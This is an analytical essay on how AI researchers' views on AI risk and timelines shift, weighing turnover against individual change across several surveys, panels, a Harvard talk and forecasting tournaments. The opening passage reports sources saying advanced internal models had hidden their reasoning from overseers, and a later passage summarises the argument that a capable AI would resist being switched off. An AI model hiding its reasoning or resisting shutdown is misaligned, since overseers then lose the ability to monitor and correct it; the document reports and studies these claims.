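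"No longer" implies a change of mind, but the models had changed too. An engineer might have thought in 2023 that a model able to hide its reasoning from its overseers would be unsafe to release. By November 2026, sources were telling Mills that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning in this way. The engineer would have learned something about the models, but may still have the same opinion of how dangerous such a model would be. Someone can also oppose a release because they fear cyberattacks, while thinking extinction very unlikely.

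Two dozen well-placed sources are enough to establish that a serious debate is taking place, but not what share of employees hold each view, because alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones.

One rough earlier indication of fear at Anthropic comes from July 2023, when Willison (2023) quoted the journalist Kevin Roose, who had found dread to be "a dominant theme" of his conversations there. Fear at the company was therefore not new in 2026, though it may have grown or spread. Anthropic has hired heavily since 2023, so even a proper survey from that year would show how individuals had changed only if it could be matched to later answers from the same people.

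Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab*, quotes Coxon as telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. Anyone who interviews him in 2028 can use that forecast as a baseline for comparing his views.

### Departures can raise or lower the average

When worried people leave a company, the remaining staff look calmer. Suppose 100 employees estimate extinction-level risk at 13% on average. If ten whose estimates average 40% resign in protest, the average among the remaining 90 is 10%. On a safety team, the least worried people may be the most likely to leave, because they have come to think the work matters less. If a team of 20 averages 25% and five members who average 10% leave, the other 15 average 30%.

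Real departures do not follow this pattern neatly. Worried people leave safety teams too. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since its formation, resigned in February 2026. His parting letter warned of a world "in peril", according to Landymore in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Others stay at companies they consider dangerous. Coxon told Booth that many colleagues agreed with him about the risks but had accepted that the race would go on, and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Whether someone leaves depends on what they think leaving would achieve, as well as on how worried they are.

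The resignations people hear about, like published changes of mind, are not a fair sample. Fortune reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post explaining his 2024 resignation from OpenAI.

Some people who leave a company stay in the field. TIME reports that Leike went on to help lead alignment work at Anthropic. Moves like this can change the average view at both companies even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one company has four employees who put the risk at 10% and one who puts it at 20%, and another has four who put it at 30%. If the person at 20% moves to the second company, the first company's average falls from 12% to 10% and the second's falls from 30% to 28%. Both workforces appear to have become less worried, although all nine people hold the same views as before.

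Coxon's case is even harder to classify. Like the group that published *AI 2027*, he hopes to tell the public what the world will look like as AI advances. If he does that to reduce the risks from advanced AI, his resignation will count as both an exit from AI research and an entry into AI safety work.

### How much the missing people could matter

Some leavers will be impossible to find, but it is possible to calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose 200 people entered AI safety, and that they averaged 18% before entry, as in the original example. Years later, 140 are still in the field and average 30%. The other 60 have left, and nobody can trace them. Since no probability can be lower than 0% or higher than 100%, the average for all 200 must lie between these limits:

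- *lowest:* 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 0% = 21%
- *highest:* 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 100% = 51%

Outsiders rose from 6% to 10%, as before, so 8 of the 20 points in the current gap arose after entry. How those 8 points divide between the field effect and exit selection depends on the missing people.

| Average among the missing 60 | Average of all 200 entrants | Field effect (points) | Exit selection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
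| 0% | 21% | −1 | 9 |
| 3.3% | 22% | 0 | 8 |
| 15% | 25.5% | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 30% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 36% | 14 | −6 |
| 100% | 51% | 29 | −21 |

Without assumptions about the missing people, the data cannot show even that joining the field made people more worried than they would otherwise have been. But the extremes are far-fetched, because all 60 would have to be certain that catastrophe will happen or certain that it won't. The second row is more useful. The field effect is positive as long as the missing people average more than 3.3%. That seems likely if most of them left because they ran out of money, and much less likely if they left because they stopped believing in the danger. Knowing why people left would therefore help, even without their probability estimates.

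On a 100-point scale, the gap between the lowest and highest possible averages equals the percentage of answers missing, here 30 points. The gap can be much wider in real surveys. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports 44 replies to a 2021 survey, a response rate of about 38%, and warns that people's views may have affected whether they answered. About 62% of answers are missing, so the average among everyone invited could lie anywhere in a 62-point range.

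Medians only partly solve the problem. If 30% of entrants are missing, the median for all entrants must lie between roughly the 29th and 71st percentiles of the answers from those who were found. That range is narrow if those people mostly agree. If their answers were as spread out as those of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, whose middle half ran from 14% to 50%, the range for the median would be nearly as wide as the range for the average. If more than half the answers are missing, the median could be any possible answer.

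A better approach is for researchers to pick 20 of the 60 missing people at random and put all their remaining effort into finding them. If they found every one, and the 20 averaged 12%, the estimate for all entrants would be 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 12% = 24.6%, which gives a field effect of 2.6 points. With only 20 people, chance could still move that figure by several points. If the researchers found only 15 of the 20, a quarter of the missing group would remain unrepresented, and the range would be 7.5 points wide instead of 30, before allowing for chance.

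## Following opinion over time

Most evidence on trends in AI researchers' opinions comes from repeated cross-sections, surveys that put the same questions to a new sample each time. They can show that the field's average opinion has moved, but not that individual researchers have changed their minds.

In a hypothetical field, 100 researchers put extinction-level risk at 10% on average. Over five years, 20 people who average 6% leave, and the remaining 80 average 11%. Forty newcomers who average 20% then arrive. The field's 120 members now average 14%, so a second survey would show a rise of 4 percentage points, even though none of the 140 people involved has changed their mind.

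Sociologists call this population turnover, and contrast it with individual change. For anyone who knows which people stayed, the split is exact:

*change in the average = stayers' own change + (everyone now − stayers now) + (stayers at the start − everyone at the start)*

In the example, the stayers' change is zero, the newcomers add 14 − 11 = 3 points, and the departures add 11 − 10 = 1 point. The 1 point from departures is exit selection. The newcomers' 3 points are entry selection here, but in a real field they would also include anything the newcomers had learned or absorbed since arriving. Any change among the stayers combines the field effect with period change.

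Repeated cross-sections don't record who stayed, because the samples contain different people. In the late 1980s the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh found a way round this that uses year of birth. Nobody's birth year changes, so people born in 1950 represent the same group in every survey, whoever happens to be in the sample. In a profession, year of entry can do the same job. The analyst fits this equation to the answers from all the surveys:

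*answer = a + b × survey year + c × entry year*

Here *b* is how much opinion moves per year among people who entered at the same time, and *c* is how much each year's entrants differ from the previous year's. Individual change is *b* multiplied by the number of years between the surveys, and turnover is *c* multiplied by the rise in the average entry year. Suppose the surveys are six years apart, *b* is 0.5 points, *c* is 0.25 points, and the average entry year moves from 2010 to 2014. Individual change then accounts for 3 points and turnover for 1.

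With this method, exit selection can be counted as individual change. If the least worried people who entered in 2015 leave the field, average worry among the remaining 2015 entrants rises, and the equation attributes the rise to people changing their minds.

### Three surveys of AI authors

AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly identical each time.

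Between 2016 and 2022, the wait researchers expected for human-level machines fell from 45 years to 38, although the forecast date moved only from 2061 to 2060. If they had still expected a 45-year wait in 2022, the date would have been 2067.

Newcomers alone could hardly have caused the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023. Suppose they made up a fifth of the 2023 sample, and everyone else still expected human-level machines in 2060. Even if every newcomer had answered 2023, the average would have fallen by only 37 × 0.2 = 7.4 years.

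| Newcomers' share of the 2023 sample | Average date they would need |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1930 |
| 20% | 1995 |
| 35% | 2023 |
| 50% | 2034 |

The last row is possible, so the argument depends on newcomers being a fairly small share. Conference author lists change a lot from year to year, but many of the new names belong to established researchers who hadn't published there the year before, and they have no obvious reason to hold unusual views. The earlier surveys also make turnover an unlikely explanation. The forecast changed by one year over six years of turnover, from 2016 to 2022, so it would be surprising if the next fifteen months of turnover had moved it by thirteen years.

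The calculation also treats 2047 as an average of people's dates, but it is the year in which their average probability reached 50%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, giving a probability for every year, and then averaged those probabilities. The turnover arithmetic is exact for the averaged probabilities but only approximate for the dates.

In 2022 the averaged curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points passes through 33% in 2047. The real curve was probably somewhat higher, so 40% is a reasonable guess. If newcomers made up a fifth of the sample, they would have to average 90% to raise the overall figure from 40% to 50%. This is possible, unlike a date of 1995, but newcomers would have to be nearly certain of something that everyone else thought less likely than not. If they made up half the sample, they would need to average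 only 60%. The case for individual change is therefore strong but not conclusive.

The results also depend on how the individual curves are fitted and combined, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. The wording of the question has a larger effect. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability of human-level machines by certain years, and the other half for the years in which certain probabilities would be reached. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a wait of 34 years and the second group's a wait of 17. The 2022 survey also used both wordings, so this difference should not create a trend. Even the 34-year wait was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

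The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the team also invited authors from four other venues. If authors at those venues had always expected human-level machines sooner, adding them would have made the average forecast earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues checked and found that respondents from the original and added venues held similar opinions.

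Most of the 13-year drop therefore probably came from individual researchers changing their minds. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and people outside the field also shortened their timelines, so the drop does not show that working in AI shortened anyone's timelines.

Answers to a closely related question were less steady. The forecast for when every occupation would be automatable was 2136 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for every task barely changed, while the forecast for every occupation was pushed back by 28 years. The task forecasts alone are therefore not enough to conclude that researchers' opinions were stable until ChatGPT.

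### Support for safety research

In the same surveys, the share of AI authors who said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Nearly all of the rise came between 2016 and 2022, while the forecast for when machines could do every task was stable. Support hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, when that forecast moved 13 years earlier. A sudden belief that human-level machines were close therefore probably doesn't explain the growth in support.

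Turnover is a much better explanation here than it was for timelines. Suppose that nobody who was in the field in 2016 changed their mind, and that 49% of this group still wanted more safety research in 2022. For total support to reach 68%, newcomers would have to make up at least 37% of the 2022 sample, even if all of them wanted more safety research. They could easily have done so in a field that grew as quickly as machine learning. If they made up 60% of the sample, about 81% of them would need to want more.

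Students who entered machine learning after 2016 had more chances to hear about AI safety before choosing the field, so such a difference is plausible. But the arguments may equally have persuaded older researchers who became more familiar with them. The published totals fit both explanations. Firebaugh's method could help separate the two if each survey's answers were broken down by year of entry.

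The question also asks people to compare the priority they want AI safety to have with its current priority, which changed between surveys. AI safety was a much larger field in 2023 than in 2016. A researcher who said "more" both times had raised the amount they thought appropriate, although their survey answer would be the same.

The results of the fourth AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, were out by October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one, and by October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A fifth survey could show how researchers respond to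 an error of 28 years, but it would have to question some of the same people again to show who changed their minds.

### The first panel, 2016 to 2019

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues were the first to ask the same AI researchers for their forecasts twice. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Of the 84 replies, 49 were complete and could be matched to the person's earlier answers. Over about three years, the date by which the group saw a 50% chance of machines that could do every task moved from 2062 to 2076.

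These researchers had come to expect a longer wait, 57 years instead of 46, while language models were improving quickly. However, the shift was not statistically significant. With only 49 people, a few large revisions can move the group's estimate by years.

The 49 were 14% of the original sample, so dropout could have skewed the results considerably. Of those who did not reply, 29% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who did, and researchers educated in Asia tended to expect human-level machines sooner. Even so, the 49 began with views close to those of the whole sample. In 2016 their combined forecast for human-level machines was 2062, only four years later than the whole sample's 2058, which Zhang and colleagues recalculated with their own averaging method. The people who dropped out may still have changed their views differently after 2016.

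Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample in 2019, whose forecast was 2060. The panel's forecast had moved 14 years later, but someone comparing only 2058 with 2060 would see little change. If both results are right, turnover must have almost cancelled out individual change. For example, if half the researchers in 2019 were newcomers and the other half expected 2076, the newcomers would have needed to expect 2044 to bring the overall forecast to 2060.

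More likely, at least one of the two results is misleading. The panel was small, and the fresh sample was asked about an easier milestone. Its question was when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The panel's question covered every task and also required machines to be cheaper. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey altered many of the original questions, including the definition of this milestone. Respondents should expect an easier milestone sooner, which could hide a real move towards longer timelines.

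Even if newcomers in the late 2010s expected human-level machines around 2044, the arrival of similar people could not account for the later drop to 2047. If such newcomers made up a fifth of the 2023 sample and everyone else expected 2060, they would have lowered the average by only about three years.

Forecasts for particular abilities moved differently. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059; in 2019, they gave it the same chance by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reflects advances in transformers, the design behind modern language models. If so, researchers revised the forecast most directly related to the new evidence and left their general timeline unchanged, as they should if they were learning from that evidence. But Grace and colleagues, who used a different averaging method, compared forecasts for 18 tasks from 2016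 with those in their later surveys and found that 15 had moved to later dates.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A larger panel, usually called LEAP, began in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, uses it to survey experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month. The panel started with 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the paper that introduced the project.

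Most monthly surveys have new questions, but in April and May 2026 LEAP repeated one from its first survey, about how much AI would affect society by 2040. The answer scale put credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each person gave a probability for every level, and the institute used these probabilities to calculate an expected level.

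The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same people gave twice, nine months apart. The group included 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

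Turnover cannot explain any of these changes, because the same people answered both times. The experts' rise of 0.20 came from individuals changing their answers, but it is unclear how much of that change would have happened to anyone, expert or not.

Whether experts' views changed more or less than outsiders' over the nine months depends on which outsiders they are compared with. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters moved nearly twice as far, so being an expert went with an extra change of −0.19. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, so in that comparison the extra change was +0.13. Neither figure estimates the field effect as defined earlier, since the experts had entered their fields long before the first survey.

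The experts were also not all AI researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that its 277 expert respondents included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. An economist who follows AI closely may be more like a superforecaster than someone who trains language models. Separate results for the computer scientists would be more useful here than the average for all experts.

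The superforecasters may have moved further because they had larger past errors to correct. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while experts had done somewhat better. But the public's average barely changed, even though the public had also been badly wrong. Superforecasters may pay more attention to how their forecasts turn out, which would make their larger shift a sign of learning.

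Chance may also have narrowed the gap. Among the 264, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. If individual changes follow a bell curve, those figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If about 55 of the 264 were superforecasters, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' changes is about 0.13 points. The gap narrowed by 0.19 points, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. The evidence that scores rose within each group is stronger, because the rise is about three times its standard error.

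### Noise in the answers

People whose opinions are stable can still give different numbers at different times, because they may think of different examples or make a different guess at what "level 8" means. If no panelist's underlying view had changed over nine months, but each answer varied around that view with a standard deviation of 0.63 points, about 13% of panelists would have risen by more than a point and another 13% would have fallen by as much. In LEAP, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. Nearly all of the large individual changes could therefore be noise, although noise would not raise a whole group's average.

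Opinion looks more fluid when changes are counted by the level each expert considered most likely. The share who chose level 8 grew from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of the experts must have changed their most likely level. Some may have needed only a slight adjustment to do so. For example, someone who gave level 7 a 36% chance and level 8 a 34% chance can change their most likely level by moving two percentage points from level 7 to level 8.

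Noise also causes regression to the mean. A panelist who usually says 7.5 but happened to say 6 in 2025 will probably give a higher answer in 2026, even without having learned anything. An analyst who followed only the most sceptical people from the first survey would find that they became more favourable to AI, and one who followed only the most enthusiastic would find that they became less so. A study of conversion that looked for people who had once put extinction-level risk below 2% would have the same problem, because some of them would have given a lower answer than they usually do. LEAP's group averages are safer because the institute did not choose anyone by their first answer.

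People who dropped out are a separate problem. The panel began with 339 experts and at least 58 superforecasters, so the 264 who answered twice are at most about two-thirds of those who could have. If a third of the experts were missing and their views had not changed, the average rise among all experts would be 0.13 rather than 0.20. To cancel the rise, the missing experts' average would have had to fall by 0.40. That seems unlikely, since the average did not fall in any group among those who stayed, but people who had lost interest in AI may have been the first to stop answering monthly surveys about it.

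Expected impact is a poor measure of worry because someone who expects AI to matter as much as agriculture may be delighted. The survey that repeated the impact question also asked when AGI would arrive. Among experts who assumed it would come this century, the median forecast was 2050. Despite the title of the institute's report, this was a single forecast, not a matched comparison of timelines from different years.

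Later surveys have not yet filled the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey of May and June 2026, which asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the June and July survey on AI's benefits. Neither reports how the same people's answers changed. If LEAP repeats the question about deaths, the first answers will provide the baseline that studies of AI risk opinion have lacked.

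### Settled opinions and lasting changes

Sarma and colleagues suggest that a panel like LEAP may help separate changes of opinion from noise. Doing this for an individual takes at least three surveys. Someone who puts extinction-level risk at 10% and a year later at 25% may have changed their mind for good, or may have been unusually pessimistic the week of the second survey. A third answer of 25% would suggest a lasting change, while a return to 10% would suggest a temporary one.

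In 2020 the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey used this idea to study American adults. They took 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which had interviewed the same people three times. If people's opinions are settled, the first and second answers both measure the same underlying opinion with some error, and they should predict the third equally well. But if people update their opinions and keep the new ones, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does.

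The results mostly fitted the view that people's opinions are settled. Their answers changed often but tended to return to where they had been. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues. On this view, public opinion changes largely because new generations replace old ones, and opinion within a profession would change mainly through whom it recruits.

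Opinion about AI is unlikely to follow that pattern completely. Kiley and Vaisey found exceptions among young people and on high-profile issues, and both fit the field rather well, since many AI researchers are young and AI has become prominent. A forecast also differs from most social attitudes, such as views on how strict parents should be, because events can prove it wrong. A person who said that no machine would solve a major open problem in mathematics before 2054 has to revise that forecast.

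Todd's own record is an example of lasting change. After joining LEAP in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd attributes the early errors to two mistakes. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, and so forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly test scores can climb once they leave the bottom of the scale. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and making more accurate forecasts afterwards. Because the correction had such specific causes, it is unlikely to reverse by the next survey.

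A survey that asked only for the most likely year would miss some changes in what researchers know and how confident they are. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. But they felt somewhat more confident in them because they had found new ways to estimate when AI would take over programming, such as measuring how much it already speeds up human programmers.

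The case for lasting change is much stronger for timelines than for risk. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for human-level machines moved 13 years earlier. Random fluctuations in individual answers could not have caused this, because they cancel out in a large sample. A temporary reaction to ChatGPT could have, because it would have affected many people at once. But if that reaction had faded, people should have expected less of AI over time, whereas LEAP's experts expected more in 2026 than in 2025.

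The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys, even as their timelines shortened. People often answer in round numbers, and the median can stay at 5% while many individuals move from 1% to 3% or from 10% to 20%. Still, a steady median is what one would expect if researchers changed their views on how fast AI is progressing but not much on how dangerous it is. Nicholas Carlini's published views followed that pattern. Surveying the same researchers about extinction-level risk three times could test whether many others' views do too.

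Whether opinions are settled also affects how to read evidence about recruitment. If AI safety researchers' estimates of risk mostly fluctuate around levels fixed before they joined, any lasting field effect must be small, and a single survey on the first day of a course may find people more worried than usual. If their estimates shift and stay shifted, one early answer predicts their later views much less well, and the field effect could be large.

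### Experience, entry year and survey year

In 2023, more experienced AI researchers were less worried, either because researchers worry less as they gain experience or because recent entrants were more worried from the start. Repeating the same kind of survey for another decade would not be enough to tell which.

A researcher's opinion could depend on how long they have been in the field, when they entered it and what has happened in the world by the time of the survey. Social scientists call these age, cohort and period effects. They are hard to separate because years in the field equal the survey year minus the entry year, so any two of these determine the third. For example, everyone who entered in 2015 and was surveyed in 2025 has ten years' experience.

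The following invented averages show the problem. They are estimates of extinction-level risk for people who entered the field in three different years.

| Entered | Surveyed in 2015 | Surveyed in 2020 | Surveyed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 2020 | – | 20% | 25% |
| 2025 | – | – | 30% |

One explanation is that news about AI raises everyone's estimate by 2 points a year, while working in the field makes people calmer and lowers their estimate by 1 point a year. Over five years, the 2015 entrants' estimate would then rise 10 points from the news and fall 5 from experience, reaching 15% in 2020.

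Another explanation is that news raises everyone's estimate by only 1 point a year and experience has no effect, but each year's entrants start with an estimate 1 point higher than the previous year's entrants have at that date. The 2015 entrants again reach 15% in 2020. Every other number in the table is also the same, so no amount of this kind of data could show which explanation is right, even from a panel that never lost a member.

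Firebaugh's method separates individual change from turnover, but it cannot divide the individual change into the effect of experience and the effect of the news. For example, it may show that opinion rises by 1 point a year among people who entered together, and that each entry year is 1 point above the previous one. Either experience or the news could have caused the rise among people who entered together.

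Comparing researchers with similar people who never joined the field can distinguish the two explanations. The first fits if these outsiders' worry rose by 2 points a year, and the second fits if it rose by 1 point. This works only if researchers and outsiders would have reacted to the news in the same way, which is the parallel-trends assumption again.

Sudden changes are easier to interpret than gradual ones. In a single year, researchers gain only a year of experience, and a field rarely replaces most of its members. If researchers who entered in the 1990s and recent graduates all shortened their timelines sharply between 2022 and 2023, an event in that period would explain the change far better than experience or turnover. AI Impacts could look for this pattern by comparing its 2022 and 2023 surveys separately for each decade of entry.

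## What happens when people are given the arguments

If learning explains why AI safety researchers are so worried, hearing their arguments should make other people more worried too. Testing this prediction is quicker than tracking a trend over decades, and an hour of argument is too short for the news to change or for anyone to leave the field. The tests so far range from a single conversation to four months of paid debate.

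### An hour of argument

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found nearly all of them through submissions to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates asked them to imagine an AI running a company and presented two arguments. One was that a highly intelligent system would fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. The other was that such a system would have an incentive to stop people from switching it off.

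For each argument, 55 researchers said at some point that it was valid, but their opinions were not very firm. At some point 58 researchers called the argument about designers' intentions invalid, and only 95 gave any answer, so at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid within the hour.

At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new in their work. Only four people didn't reply, so dropout can't have distorted the results much.

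The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because it did not ask what the effect was. Someone who came away with a clearer idea of why the arguments fail could truthfully answer yes. Of those who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Chance could explain that difference, but one would expect the opposite if "lasting effect" usually meant "became more worried". Some people also used the phrase loosely or changed their minds later. Of 19 researchers who had told Gates in the interview that they had not changed their minds about anything, seven reported a lasting effect months later.

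New actions at work are a stricter measure, but also hard to connect with persuasion. Eleven researchers who had expressed some interest in alignment research answered the follow-up question, and none had done anything new. The 12 who had done something new had either told Gates they wouldn't work on alignment or given no answer on the subject.

Gates had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many researchers would have reported a change in their beliefs since the winter without an interview. The email also came from the person who had interviewed them for an hour, so some may have answered yes out of politeness. About half of the researchers thought the conversation had mattered, but the survey does not show that they became more worried.

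The Harvard event of March 2026 provides better evidence on that point, because the audience gave probabilities before and after it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

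According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the average estimate of extinction-level risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people whose answers could be matched. Twenty-nine chose a higher answer bracket, six chose a lower one and 54 stayed in the same one. The people who had heard least about the subject changed their answers most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
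|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The overall rise is too large for that, but the talk may have changed people's answers more than their beliefs. Attendees saw the same questions again minutes after hearing a speaker argue for one answer, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to give it. Anonymity would have reduced that pressure but not removed it.

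Soares, whose arguments were being tested, is also an author of the paper. The anonymous answers and fixed brackets left little room to influence the main result, but a study by someone with no stake in the outcome would be more convincing.

People who left early could affect the result more. Of the 129 people who took the first survey, 40 do not appear in the matched results. If those 40 did not change their minds, the average rise for all 129 was 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

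Before the talk, the audience's average was already 34 points above the 16.2% that AI authors gave in 2023. The talk added 6.4 points, less than a fifth of that distance. It is tempting to conclude that selection did five times as much as persuasion, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The 34 points include earlier learning. Of the 89 attendees, 73 had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments, which may be why they arrived worried.
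- Some of the distance comes from differences between the two surveys.
- Nobody gave the talk to the AI authors. People who chose to attend may have been easier to persuade.
- The comparison depends on the scale. The audience's odds rose by a factor of about 1.3. The same factor would take an AI author from 16.2% to 20%, a rise of less than 4 points.

Before the event, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who barely knew them. If a first encounter with the arguments typically adds 12 points and the effect lasts, people who first encountered them years ago should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. The effect may wear off, or newcomers who attend an event with such a title may be unusually worried to begin with. The least familiar group also had only 15 people, so a real difference of ten points could have gone unnoticed. Asking the audience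 again after six months, as Gates did, would show how much of the rise lasted.

### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament ran from June to October, which gave people far longer to persuade each other. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of catastrophe. They made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them in teams. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

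The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. At the end, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed each other's evidence impartially. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when a forecast cannot be proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

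The overestimate does suggest that the people who made it had spent a lot of time with others who were worried about AI. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because a sincere belief in the argument would produce the same pattern. Someone who believes that AI will become uncontrollable once it greatly exceeds human ability has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the years before then.

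Participants responded to discussion, but apparently more within groups than between them. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the spread in superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% over the tournament. Yet the superforecasters' final median was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts. The spread among the AI experts grew by 35%, but only nine of them answered, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

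The tournament also exposed participants to the arguments less intensely than its four-month length suggests, as AI was only one of several subjects. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Another wanted calls to discuss disagreements in depth and doubted that comment threads were enough. One commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters.

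The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much closer contact. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks examining whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would not recover.

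The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, first read a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history. Each participant then had a call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarize each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31.

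| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 points to 19.9, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. In log-odds it shrank by only 8%. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Another raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.

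Even in the worried group, the debate explains little of the fall in estimates. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Those three cases are mostly period change, since people outside the project could see the same response. Another member moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI. A permanent takeover would count as extinction-level in this report's sense, so this person may have been just as worried as before. One gave no reason. The last had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which is the only explanation that clearly sounds like learning from the project.

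The sceptics' reactions are evidence against the theory that people doubt AI risk because they don't know the arguments. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side gave. The sceptics could explain why AIs with different goals might all resist being switched off, why developers might cut corners and why nobody yet knew how to make a very capable AI safe. After 80 hours on the subject, they still put the risk near one in a thousand. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may summarise an argument accurately without fully understanding it, but few AI researchers on either side could have passed a stricter test.

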